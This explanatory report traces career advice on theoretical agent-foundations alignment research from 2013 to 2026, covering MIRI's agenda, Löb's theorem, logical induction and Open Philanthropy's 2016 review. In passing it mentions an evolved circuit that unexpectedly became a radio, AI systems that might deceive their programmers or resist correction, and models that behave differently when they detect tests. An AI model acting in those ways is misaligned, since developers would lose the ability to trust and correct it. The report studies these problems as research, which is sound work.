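# Career advice on theoretical agent-foundations alignment research: how it changed from 2013 to 2026

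## What agent foundations research is and how it differs from empirical alignment work

Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual research on what it means to reason, decide and be an agent, done in the hope of making very capable AI safe. For most of its history the main place to do it was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), a count of the field's organisations and staff, dates MIRI's founding to 2000 and lists its agent foundations work as a ten-person effort that closed in 2024. In the mid-2010s a mathematician who asked how to help with AI safety would probably soon have heard about MIRI. By 2026 most advisers would send the same person towards machine-learning experiments or policy, though some still argue for theory.

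AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. Developers can observe only what a system does in the situations they put it in, and it may do well there in ways nobody anticipated. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), MIRI's statement of its research programme, gives an example from a 2002 experiment. A search algorithm was set to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. Instead, it turned the tracks of its circuit board into a crude radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant would never have produced that solution. The circuit was harmless, but a system that plans better than people do might find equally unforeseen ways of meeting its goals, and by then its developers might be unable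 to correct it.

### From experiments to theorems

*AI safety technical research*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice aimed at social impact, places most technical safety work on a spectrum from empirical to theoretical. Empirical alignment research means running experiments on existing machine-learning models. Theoretical alignment research, which includes agent foundations, is mathematical and conceptual work, often about systems that nobody has built yet.

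An empirical alignment researcher might start the day suspecting that a model behaves better when it can tell it is being tested. She writes a few hundred scenarios, disguises half of them so they don't look like tests, and runs the model through them all. The first results look dramatic until she finds a bug in the scoring script. By evening she has a graph that her colleagues can argue about. Tests of this general kind make up a large share of the field. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey, lists 34 papers on tests of what models can do and 11 more on whether models understand their own situation.

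*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) illustrates how research at the theoretical end is done. It examines when an agent that could rewrite its own decision-making would not want to. The paper describes an agent by its policy, a table of which action it takes on each observation, and pairs every policy that involves self-editing with a twin that behaves identically from the outside but never edits itself. It then assumes that only outward behaviour affects how well the agent does. The proof takes a few lines, because the twin does just as well under that assumption, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

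The researchers call their own result "not very satisfying" because the agent in the theorem picks its entire policy at once. No earlier stage of the agent ever has to trust a later one, and they had set out to study that trust. They then try an agent that chooses one action at a time, but this proof needs a stronger assumption, which comes close to supposing that the agent believes its own decisions are good. So they look for a weaker assumption.

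An experiment can show researchers that their hypothesis is wrong, but a theorist can prove a theorem correctly and still not know whether its definitions capture anything that matters in a real system. No procedure settles that question, and a theorist may spend years without an answer. Much of the later disagreement about theory careers stems from this uncertainty.

Theoretical and empirical work also suit different people. For engineers, 80,000 Hours repeats a rough test from Google DeepMind's safety team, which is whether you can reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. For theory, its test is whether you could have got into a top-ten doctoral programme in mathematics or theoretical computer science if you had aimed for one as an undergraduate. It distinguishes research leads, who propose projects and set direction, from research contributors, who carry out the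 research, and warns that theory has few jobs for contributors. A newcomer to theory is therefore more likely to need their own research direction early.

### Highly reliable agent design

MIRI's name for the core of its programme was highly reliable agent design, or HRAD. The clearest short account of it comes from a sceptic. Daniel Dewey led technical AI safety work at Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, which has since become Coefficient Giving. Dewey's *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017) defines HRAD as an attempt to describe the basic aspects of reasoning and decision-making in a complete, principled and theoretically satisfying way. He lists four topics:

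- Epistemology: a theory of how an AI system should learn about a world that contains it. Ray Solomonoff's classic theory of induction has a predictor watching a stream of bits from outside, whereas a real system's own computer is among the things it has to predict.
- Decision theory: a theory of what to choose when other things in the world copy or predict the choice. Two identical programs play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. Standard causal reasoning recommends betrayal to each, though the two are bound to act alike.
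- Logical uncertainty: a theory of probability for facts that follow from what one already knows but take too long to work out. A reasoner may have the full plan of a Rube Goldberg machine and still not know which of two chutes the ball will come out of. (MIRI's work on logical induction belongs here.)
- Vingean reflection: a theory of how to judge a reasoner cleverer than oneself, with a name that honours the novelist Vernor Vinge. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Vingean reflection*, gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers could not foresee its moves against Garry Kasparov, but from the way it searched they had good grounds to believe that it was trying to win.

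Ideally, the four pieces would fit together into one description of a system that reasons and acts in pursuit of a goal. The description would ignore how long the computation takes, which puts many people off, but Soares and Fallenstein defend this choice with an example from the history of chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. Claude Shannon answered this in 1950 by describing an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves and works backwards from the ends. No computer could run it, but it gave programmers the ideas they needed to build practical shortcuts and explain why they worked. MIRI wanted a similar idealized description of reasoning in general.

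In Dewey's reconstruction of the case for urgency, people may no longer be able to intervene in what an AI system does once it passes some level of capability. Designers who lack a satisfying account of how the system should reason will make many mistakes, and even minor ones could be catastrophic, so that understanding has to come first. Dewey accepted much of this argument but thought the research itself was unlikely to make a large difference.

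Agent foundations is broader than HRAD. Soares and Fallenstein's agenda also covered systems that tolerate correction by their programmers and ways for a system to learn what people value.

### An agent that cannot trust its own logic

One problem from the Vingean reflection list illustrates this kind of research. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent with a default action, such as doing nothing, and a clever but untrusted component that suggests alternatives. The agent also has a formal theory T, which is a fixed set of axioms and rules such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Each suggestion must come with a proof in T that the new action will do at least as well as the default. If the proof is valid, the agent acts on the suggestion; otherwise it takes the default. Anyone who believes that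 T proves only true things can see that this agent will not, in expectation, do worse than its default.

The component now suggests that the agent replace itself with a successor of the same design, which also reasons in T but has, say, a faster search. This seems safe as long as the successor's default is no worse than the old one. The successor will either take its default or act on a proof in T that something else is at least as good, and if T proves it, it is true.

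The agent has to carry out that argument inside T, because proofs in T are all it acts on. One step refuses to go through. Write □φ for "T proves φ". The agent does not know which statements its successor will go on to prove, so it needs □φ → φ ("if T proves φ, then φ") for every φ that might come up. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955, puts this out of reach: if T proves □φ → φ, then T already proves φ. The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, on which no consistent theory of this strength can prove its own consistency:

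1. Suppose T proves □φ → φ. Add "not φ" to T as an extra axiom and call the result T*.
2. T* proves that T does not prove φ. For if T did, φ would be true, and T* contains "not φ".
3. "T does not prove φ" amounts to "adding 'not φ' to T leads to no contradiction", and that is the statement that T* is consistent.
4. So T* proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, T* is inconsistent.
5. Adding "not φ" to T therefore leads to a contradiction, which means that T proves φ.

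So the agent gets its assurance only for statements it has already proved, where it doesn't need it. But a better successor is meant to prove things its parent has not. Adding the missing assurance to T as an axiom about T itself doesn't help either. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove every φ, including the claim that the default is the worst policy available, and the agent could use that claim to approve anything.

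An AI that improves itself will mostly make modest changes, such as moving to new hardware or searching faster, while keeping its goals and logic. To make each change, it must endorse a reasoner much like itself. An agent that relies only on proof cannot endorse even a reasoner this similar, because it would first have to check every conclusion that reasoner will ever reach.

An agent can also trust its later selves too much. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose only goal is that a certain button eventually gets pressed. It can press the button now, or wait and face the same choice a moment later. It reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or have found a sound argument that the button will get pressed anyway, so it can safely wait. Every later self reasons the same way, so the button is never pressed. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination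 paradox. A good solution has to let the agent approve safe rewrites of itself without letting it put off its task indefinitely.

MIRI researchers discuss two partial answers. The first is a ladder of theories that starts with T₀, which is ZFC. Each theory above it adds the axiom that whatever the one below proves is true. An agent that starts with T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, and so on down to T₀, so it gets exactly seven rewrites. The second is an endless sequence in which each theory trusts the next, but only for statements of a restricted form, such as "at no time does the AI destroy the world", where a computation can check each moment separately. This permits unlimited rewrites. Researchers outside MIRI worked on the difficulty too. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) considers a blunter remedy, in which the second agent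 may prove theorems but may not act. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) offers two new logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the obstacle.

The wider question of when an agent will keep some property as it modifies itself is called the tiling agents problem, after the way a tile repeats across a floor. The name comes from *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a draft by the MIRI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff that first described the Löbian obstacle. Demski and colleagues define one agent as trusting another if it would not choose to modify the other when given the chance. Under that definition the problem also covers people, since alignment becomes the question of when humans would have no reason to want an AI system to be different.

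Nobody builds AI systems that act only on proofs. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced its paper on Vingean reflection, concedes that real agents are unlikely to rely entirely on formal proof, but defends the setting as the best available model of abstract reasoning. Fallenstein and Soares had some evidence that the problem was not limited to logic, because a system that used probabilities instead of proofs ran into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. However, Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, and the group's own theorems make use of this. Those results are sketches, and in March 2025, about twelve years after the problem got its name, Demski and colleagues wrote that such theorems have "a long way to go" before they offer significant practical advice.

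### Theory that is not agent foundations

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is also a nonprofit that does theoretical alignment research, and people often confuse its work with agent foundations. ARC studies trained neural networks, the kind of system that companies build. It aims to explain a network's behaviour from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, well enough to predict what the network will do without running it. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes an algorithm that uses the weights of a simple kind of network to estimate its average output over random inputs. Averaged over possible weights, the algorithm takes less computation than running the network on samples. If the method extended to large models, developers could estimate the chance of a disastrous behaviour too rare to have shown up in any test.

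ARC's theoretical work can be shown to fail in a way that MIRI's could not, because its estimates either beat sampling or don't. Paul Christiano, who returned to run ARC in August 2026, calls its programme a falsifiable bet in *Returning to ARC* (2026). He thinks there is a significant chance that, if the programme is going to fail, ARC will find out within six to twelve months. Dewey's objection to HRAD, that a theory of ideal reasoners may never fit neural networks, mostly doesn't apply to ARC's research, which starts from the networks.

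The boundary is less clear elsewhere. The annual survey's *Theory* page has separate entries for agent foundations (10 papers), tiling agents (4), and ARC's line of work (5). It also has one for a "learning-theoretic agenda", which seeks a mathematical theory of intelligent agents and could easily count as agent foundations. The counts are rough, as the survey's compilers spent about two hours on each entry.

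This confusion can mislead people choosing a career. 80,000 Hours writes that people with a very strong background in mathematics or theoretical computer science will probably suit "theoretical alignment research". Of its five examples of such research, two are ARC's and none is on Dewey's four topics. Its example of a nonprofit that employs theoretical contributors is also ARC. It would be a mistake to read this advice as encouragement to work on Löb's theorem, or to read Dewey's doubts about HRAD as a reason to avoid ARC.

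### Who gives the advice, and what a recommendation is

Among the regular advisers, only 80,000 Hours focuses mainly on careers. It labels its guide to technical safety research "Recommended", meaning that this career may be the best way for people who are well suited to it to have a social impact. The label covers the whole range of research from experiments to theorems, so it isn't a judgment on agent foundations in particular. 80,000 Hours also holds that a person's fit for a role probably matters more to their impact than which role it is.

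Funders give career advice mostly by implication. Dewey was weighing how much support HRAD research should get, and a grant-maker can reasonably think a field has enough money but still want one more gifted person in it. Research groups give advice while trying to hire. In a post advertising ARC's open jobs, Christiano writes that he would "strongly recommend considering working at ARC" to anyone who cares about AI safety. He is probably sincere, since he took the job himself, but he is recommending one employer.

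Individual researchers give the most specific advice, and it can go against the direction of their institutions. Abram Demski lost his job when MIRI shut its Agent Foundations team in 2024. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), he reports that several people, some of them at MIRI, told him to continue roughly the same research.

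## 2013–2016: Mathematics as a recommended way into alignment research

In 2013 MIRI narrowed its focus to mathematical research. As the Singularity Institute, it had divided its time between research, training in rational thinking and an annual conference. By April it had a new name, a separate organisation ran the training, and Singularity University had taken over the conference. MIRI (2013) announced that it would do less public outreach and concentrate on "Friendly AI math research". Friendly AI was its term for what people now call aligned AI.

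One attraction of mathematics was that academics paid attention to it. Within hours of MIRI publishing its first mathematical result, the well-known mathematicians John Baez and Timothy Gowers were discussing it online. MIRI estimated in *2013 in Review* that it had published about as much Friendly AI research that year as in all earlier years combined. MIRI specialised further under *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), which left most outreach and questions of strategy to institutes at Oxford, Cambridge and MIT, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, and others.

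In 2015 there were few other places to work on alignment. GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew, reviewed the field that August. Its report, *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, puts the annual budgets of MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each and mentions a couple of newer organisations. The largest sum available was $10 million that Elon Musk had given the Future of Life Institute to distribute to researchers. MIRI noted that year that the first competition for long-term AI safety grants and the first safety and ethics sessions at the main AI conferences had only just taken place. Few machine-learning researchers worked on alignment, and a student who wanted to run alignment experiments would have had hardly anywhere to apply.

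It was also unclear what systems those experiments would have used, because nobody knew what engineers would eventually build a very capable AI from. Soares and Fallenstein still placed superintelligence "firmly in the domain of futurism". A mathematician could start anyway, because what counts as good reasoning did not depend on how such an AI would be built.

### The case for early theory

Soares and Fallenstein's technical agenda gave an argument for this. To trust a system, they wrote, its designers need to understand exactly what problem it is meant to solve and why this particular system can be expected to solve it. The second kind of understanding requires a working design, but the first can be developed earlier, and Soares and Fallenstein expected it to help whether smarter-than-human systems arrived in ten years or a hundred.

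They chose their problems by four criteria. A problem had to be tractable, meaning that someone could make progress on it immediately. It had to be uncrowded, so they left out program verification, which they considered crucial but which many people already studied. It had to be focused, meaning more useful for building aligned systems than for building capable ones. And it had to be something people could not safely hand over to AI.

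The last test reflects Soares and Fallenstein's expectation that AI systems would do much of the research on the way to superintelligence. An automated engineer with poor eyesight could still make good contributions to computer vision, but nobody could safely ask a system with reasons to deceive its programmers to work out how to keep such systems correctable. People also struggle to delegate questions they can't yet state clearly. Without probability theory, for example, they couldn't ask a machine for better approximations to an ideal Bayesian reasoner. They would have to ask for good ways to revise one's confidence in things, and would have trouble judging the answer.

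Soares and Fallenstein raised an objection to their own list. Decision theory and logical uncertainty sound like general AI research, so progress on them might help people build powerful systems as much as safe ones. They granted that it might help with both, but thought it would help much more with safety. They argued that builders might reach superintelligence without this theory, using crude methods they don't fully understand, such as the causal reasoning that leads an agent to betray its own copy. But builders would be unlikely to get an aligned system that way.

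They also accepted that such early work might prove irrelevant, but judged that not preparing was a much larger risk. That is a reasonable argument for starting early, but a weaker one for this particular research, because it depends on a theory of ideal reasoners applying to whatever engineers end up building. Nobody could check that in 2014. Not knowing what future AI would look like made theory attractive, but it also made it hard to tell whether this was the right theory.

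### Whom MIRI wanted

In *course recommendations for friendliness*, a study list from around the time MIRI changed its name, Louie Helm recalled that he had first thought Friendly AI was a programming problem but found it was mostly a mathematical one. When people asked him what to study, he recommended mathematics and theoretical computer science. A colleague added in the comments that MIRI was not looking for great programmers at this stage. The colleague admitted that most of the open problems were still philosophical, and said the job was to turn them into mathematics, perhaps new mathematics, and then solve them. One reader doubted the need for new mathematics, arguing that existing mathematics seemed powerful enough to express most problems and that the subject was still too confused to say what kind of mathematics the answers would require.

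The reader had a point, and it helps explain why Helm's list was so broad, running from set theory and logic through quantum computing to cognitive science. It also suggests who would do well at MIRI. MIRI had few well-defined problems to offer a gifted problem solver. It needed people who could find the theorem in a vague puzzle about agents, which in 80,000 Hours' terms makes them research leads more than contributors.

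MIRI later replaced Helm's list with *A Guide to MIRI's Research* by Nate Soares. Soares wrote that the institute's work looked "much more like pure mathematics than software engineering or practical machine learning". He advised students to learn some set theory, computability, logic and probability, then pick one topic that interested them and study it in depth. He asked them not to grind through textbooks for the sake of it.

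According to Soares, researchers generally joined in one of two ways. Some came to a MIRI workshop and got to know the staff, though workshops were small and could be a long time apart. Others made progress on their own. The quickest way was to read the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a website where researchers posted unfinished results, find a problem that people were stuck on, and solve it. Soares warned that the posts could be hard to follow because researchers wrote them for people who already knew the background. MIRI also ran a summer fellows programme and supported local study groups called MIRIx.

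The workshops produced job candidates, but there were very few jobs. In autumn 2016, MIRI employed seven technical researchers and hoped to grow eventually to between 13 and 17, so a mathematics student could follow Soares's advice perfectly and still have almost no chance of being paid to do the work.

### The 2015 career review

In December 2015, 80,000 Hours published *How to pursue a career in research to lower the risks*, a career review for which its staff interviewed leading academics, the head of MIRI and managers at AI companies. They wanted to give practical guidance to the growing number of people who had already decided to work on AI risk, and left judging the importance of that risk to others, such as the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom.

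The review divides the field into strategic research, forecasting and technical research, and includes roles for economists, philosophers and historians as well as computer scientists and mathematicians. It recommends the career to people who care a lot about the issues and enjoy both research and philosophical questions. For technical research, it adds that candidates should be in, or realistically able to do well in, a top-20 PhD or master's programme in computer science or mathematics. It describes a PhD as the natural next step, though some people could skip it.

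80,000 Hours also reported that some organisations, particularly those with strong academic ties, had more trouble finding researchers they wanted to hire than raising money. Its staff cautioned that this was recent and might reverse. The pattern was probably less true of MIRI, which had no university backing and at the end of 2016 still described itself as fairly short of funds. The talent shortage in AI safety therefore did not mean that MIRI had money waiting for new hires.

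The review describes the field as professionally risky, because the wider academic community did not yet respect it much or have a settled place for it. People who left had good fallback options, especially in the technology industry, but these depended on their background. A computer scientist who gave up on AI safety had an obvious market for their skills, while someone who had spent three years on Löb's theorem might need to retrain.

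MIRI recommended mathematics as the way into alignment research, as Helm and Soares show. In 2015, 80,000 Hours instead listed computer science and mathematics together as preparation for one of three kinds of work, and its summary didn't single out MIRI's agenda. MIRI's advice also included machine learning. Helm's list had courses on machine learning and AI, Soares's guide recommended Andrew Ng's online machine learning course, and by September 2016 MIRI had a second research agenda, devoted to machine learning, to which Soares referred his readers. When career guides later made machine learning the default, they departed much further from MIRI's advice than from what 80,000 Hours had said.

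### Logical induction

The period's main result dealt with logical uncertainty. Soares had written in his guide that no formal theory of it yet existed, and in September 2016 MIRI offered one. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) gave a condition that a reasoner's beliefs about mathematics should meet, and an algorithm that meets it. Two of the five researchers, Scott Garrabrant and Andrew Critch, had become MIRI research fellows only since August 2015.

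Ordinary probability theory does not allow a reasoner to be uncertain about mathematical facts it has not yet worked out. Let φ be the statement that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If A implies B, the laws of probability require B to be at least as likely as A. If φ is true, it follows from arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. A perfectly rational reasoner must then be at least as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2, even without calculating any digits of π.

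Garrabrant and colleagues replaced this demand with a weaker one, which they built from a stock market:

1. On each day n, the reasoner puts a price between 0 and 1 dollar on every mathematical statement. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents expresses a belief of 50%.
2. A slow theorem-prover publishes a growing list of proved statements, D₁, D₂ and so on. On day n, for example, the list might hold everything that the standard axioms of arithmetic can prove in at most n characters.
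3. Traders buy and sell shares at the day's prices. Each trader is a computer program, and the time it takes to decide on its orders for day n may grow no faster than a polynomial in n, such as n² or n⁵.
4. Some statements have neither a proof nor a disproof, so their shares never pay out. To value a trader's holdings anyway, the researchers consider every "world" W, meaning every way of labelling statements true or false that elementary logic can't yet rule out given Dₙ.
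5. Write Tᵢ for the trader's deal on day i, including the cash it paid or received. The trader exploits the market if the set of values W(T₁ + … + Tₙ), taken over all days n and all worlds W still open on day n, has a lower limit but no upper limit.

A reasoner meets the logical induction criterion if no polynomial-time trader with a fixed limit on its losses can make unlimited profits by trading at the reasoner's prices. Such a reasoner is called a logical inductor.

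Suppose a reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the proof appears, the trader can lose at most what it has spent. After that, every share is worth a dollar, so the trader gains 50 cents a day without end. A logical inductor therefore can't keep that price.

Most of the other results are proved by showing that if the reasoner lacked some good property, a trader could make money from the lack. For instance, prices must eventually settle, because if the price of φ kept swinging from below 40 cents to above 60, a trader could buy a share at each low, sell it at each high, and make at least 20 cents each time. In the limit, theorems cost $1, contradictions cost nothing, and the probability that one of two mutually exclusive statements is true equals the sum of their probabilities.

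More surprisingly, a logical inductor can learn to price statements correctly before they are proved. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. For each n, the statement "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down but may take an enormous time to check. If the prices of such statements stayed low, a trader could profit from them again and again, so the inductor must learn the pattern and, in the long run, price the nth statement near $1 by day n. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy learning to trust Ramanujan's unproved claims after enough of them had checked out. When there is no pattern a trader could find, the inductor learns the right odds. For example, if the digits of π really are hard to predict, it will give a distant digit about a 10% chance of being a 7.

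Logical inductors also learn to trust their own future beliefs more than their present ones, which connects them to the agent that could not trust its successor. The market can include a statement that amounts to "my price is below 50 cents". At 49 cents the statement is true and traders should buy; at 50 cents it is false and they should sell. If a trader switched abruptly from buying to selling, the market would have no stable price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to vary smoothly with prices, so that there is a price in between at which the trader neither buys nor sells.

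They then proved that a logical inductor exists by building one. Their algorithm lists every possible polynomial-time trader, caps each one's losses, and merges them into a single firm in which traders further down the list carry less weight. On day n, it searches for prices at which the firm's orders that day can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist. Over all time the firm gains less than a dollar, so it doesn't exploit the market. If any trader exploited the market, the firm would too, so no trader does.

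The algorithm is computable but useless in practice, because it finds its prices by brute force. It tries one list of prices after another and checks each against every combination of true and false for the statements the firm is trading. Twenty statements give about a million combinations, and the firm takes on new traders every day.

The other obstacle, which faster hardware would not remove, is that nobody can know in general how long to wait for a good answer. Suppose a program could calculate, for every theorem and every threshold below $1, a day after which the theorem's price stays above that threshold. Anyone could then find out whether a statement is provable by searching for a proof while watching for the price to miss one of these deadlines. The search would eventually find a proof of any theorem, and any other statement would eventually miss a deadline because its price settles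 below $1. Logicians have known since the 1930s that no program can decide provability in this way, so no program can calculate the deadlines. A price of 60 cents today may be close to its final value or far from it.

Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use" and have "abysmal runtime". Their algorithm also cannot decide which questions are worth thinking about. They compared logical induction to Solomonoff's theory of induction. No computer can run Solomonoff's method, but its basic idea of consulting many experts and rewarding the accurate ones is now common in statistics and machine learning. The researchers hoped that logical induction would also lead to useful algorithms, but they did not have any yet.

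Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues valued the criterion most, and *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), the shorter version published the following year, puts it first. From decades of writing on the subject, they had collected 17 properties that people wanted from a reasoner under logical uncertainty. They designed their algorithm to meet only two of these, that it be computable and that nobody be able to exploit it in practice, and ten more followed. To a theorist, that is good evidence that they found the right definition. It is much weaker evidence that the definition would ever make an AI system safer, a question Open Philanthropy's reviewers were already raising about MIRI's earlier papers.

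## 2016–2017: Open Philanthropy's review and the first estimates of the work's value

In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to add four to six full-time researchers to its existing seven. Open Philanthropy's staff first had to judge the quality of MIRI's research. They found this especially hard because MIRI was outside universities and its questions often belonged to no established subfield, so few people had the background to evaluate them. The staff organised a review and later published much of what the reviewers wrote.

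### Five results, twelve reviewers

MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy:

- *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, which gets a proof-checking program called HOL to reason about its own proofs.
- *Optimal Predictors*, an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy on estimating the answers to problems that take too long to compute.
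- *Inductive Coherence*, which gives an algorithm whose probabilities for mathematical statements come to respect the logical relations between them.
- *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, on how to learn from results that arrive later and later.
- A result on logical induction, which MIRI had not yet published.

Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff, because it wanted to know what one more hire would contribute.

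Seven computer science professors and one graduate student reviewed the work as outsiders. The other four reviewers were Open Philanthropy's technical advisors: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, reprints the email in which Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, explained what each group would assess. He asked the outsiders whether the arguments were sound, whether the results were new and hard to get, and whether they improved anyone's understanding of reasoning with limited computing time. He did not ask them about AI risk. He asked the advisors how far the results advanced MIRI's own agenda, whatever they thought of that agenda, and how much additional results like these would help with AI risk.

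MIRI had asked to keep logical induction confidential, so no outsider reviewed it. Dewey and Christiano heard a presentation on it and wrote reviews of the presentation. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. At the end, the staff and advisors met for a day to compare impressions.

### What the reviewers thought of the papers

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) shows how widely opinions differed. In the HOL paper, Fallenstein and Kumar implemented the ladder of theories described earlier in working code, building its rungs by assuming that certain very large infinite sets exist. The outside reviewer guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. The reviewer called the work an important milestone, but noted that nobody had yet tried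 it on an actual self-updating program.

*Asymptotic Convergence* received much worse reviews. One reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive its main results in a day or two. Another found gaps in the proofs, could not confirm the main theorem, and asked why the paper ignored the simplest known method, which averages experts' forecasts, weighted by their past records.

Soares replied that the paper includes an example designed to defeat that method. Suppose someone flips a coin and uses the result, 1 or 0, as the answer to a long series of questions, then flips again for a much longer series. The forecaster learns the answers only when each series ends. One expert always predicts 1, another always predicts 0, and a third always says 50%, which is the best anyone can do. If the latest series came up 1, the expert who always predicts 1 now has the best record, because that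 series outweighs everything before it. The averaging method therefore starts the next series by predicting 1 with near certainty, and half the time it is badly wrong. MIRI's algorithm learns to follow the expert who says 50%. Soares agreed, however, that the algorithm was easy to find.

Reviewers of *Inductive Coherence* mostly doubted its purpose. One noted that the algorithm's running time grows doubly exponentially, and suspected that no program could compute how close an early estimate was to its final value. The same reviewer, who had looked quickly at a few other MIRI papers, thought their writers were clever but had "no real computer science sensibilities". Soares answered that MIRI deliberately chose questions that fit badly with established methods, hoping that some deep problems were easy but lay outside the usual areas of research. He called MIRI's best results "low-hanging fruit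 on strange branches".

The advisors asked whether any of this would make AI safer. One of them expected future systems to reason by rules of thumb and use logic only where it helped, so puzzles about proof would hardly affect them. The same advisor added that if AI did turn out to work by proving theorems, it would probably take longer to arrive, and there would be easier ways around the difficulty.

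Another advisor complained that *Inductive Coherence* guaranteed good behaviour only eventually, whereas a real system thinks for a limited time and then acts. As an example of better research, the advisor cited work on Q-learning, a popular way of training a system by reward. Researchers had understood that Q-learning systematically overestimates how good the system's situation is, and had corrected this in a new version that also performed better. Soares did not object to such research, but thought machine-learning researchers would do it without MIRI.

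Open Philanthropy reported that the reviewers found the work overall "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with the HOL paper as a notable exception and mixed opinions on *Optimal Predictors*. It compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisors stressed the lack of supervision and thought a supervised student would have achieved substantially more in that time. This matters for anyone considering a job in theory, because a researcher outside a university may have nobody to point out that a problem has a known solution or that a proof has a gap.

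A weakness of the comparison is that it rests on a few results chosen to show what newer staff could do, and outsiders had not seen the one that most impressed people the following year.

### The 20-year condition

The advisors generally did not believe that solving the problems on MIRI's agenda would be crucial for reducing the risk. Some thought solutions would help but would be hard to find. The advisors agreed most strongly that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years (by 2036). Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

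Ten years later, the condition looks likely to hold. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that AI capabilities are still improving exponentially and that AI is starting to accelerate its own development. These systems are neural networks, as the advisors supposed. Agent foundations has not produced much that the people building them can use, and Demski and colleagues admitted in 2025 that this was true of their theorems on trust.

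The forecast has not been fully tested, because nobody has yet had to align a system far more capable than people. Windows on Theory finds that models become more aligned as they become more capable, but not fast enough to match the higher stakes. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) argues that some earlier worries do not apply to language models, which supports the advisors. But it also guesses that alignment work is only 10–20% done and may not be finished in time.

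Open Philanthropy's staff and advisors also had an intuition that safety research would do the most good when closely tied to the most advanced machine learning. They did not mention a drawback of this approach. *What just happened?* (2026) argues that alignment researchers played a major part in advancing AI capabilities over the past decade, and helped the three leading companies push towards general AI in the name of safety. If this is right, research tied to advanced machine learning looks worse than it did in 2016, but that is no reason to think HRAD would have worked.

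### MIRI's answer

Soares had sent Beckstead his predictions before the reviews began. He gave *Asymptotic Convergence* an 8% chance of a "good" from an outside reviewer and a 57% chance of a "meh". He was too pessimistic about the HOL paper, giving it only a 10% chance of a "good". He was too optimistic about the proofs in *Asymptotic Convergence*, writing that he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result incorrect. MIRI's Jessica Taylor later published clarifications to fill the gaps.

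Soares thought the reviewers had missed what made the two papers on logical uncertainty interesting. One described a way to respect logical relations, such as the rule that the probabilities of mutually exclusive statements cannot add up to more than 1. The other described a way to learn from observed patterns, such as the frequency of each digit in π. Neither method impressed him on its own, but their simplest versions were incompatible, and attempts to combine their advantages led to logical induction.

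He repeated that MIRI did not expect advanced AI to work by logic, and said he used logic because it was the best tool mathematicians had for stating claims such as "this program outputs 7". He also agreed that people would probably not have a principled understanding of the first systems smarter than humans. He thought two other disagreements explained most of the difference in priorities. He expected it to be much harder to align such systems without that understanding, and he thought basic research could more easily change which kind of powerful AI came first.

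So far he has been wrong about the second point, because companies kept scaling up neural networks and no theory of reasoning diverted them. The first point is still in dispute.

Yudkowsky questioned whether impressive mathematics was the right thing to look for. In an email that Soares excerpts, he argued that a technique usable in a safe AI will probably have a very simple core that will seem obvious to a reviewer who hasn't struggled with the problem. He thought a difficult proof was more likely to mean that researchers were still confused. This may well be true of some conceptual advances, but if a capable outsider can't tell a breakthrough from a triviality, they have to take MIRI's word for it. Soares hoped that MIRI's mathematical intuitions would become easier to judge as the organization built up a record of problems solved or not solved. Someone deciding in 2016 whether to join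 had only the beginning of such a record.

### Half a million dollars, with strong reservations

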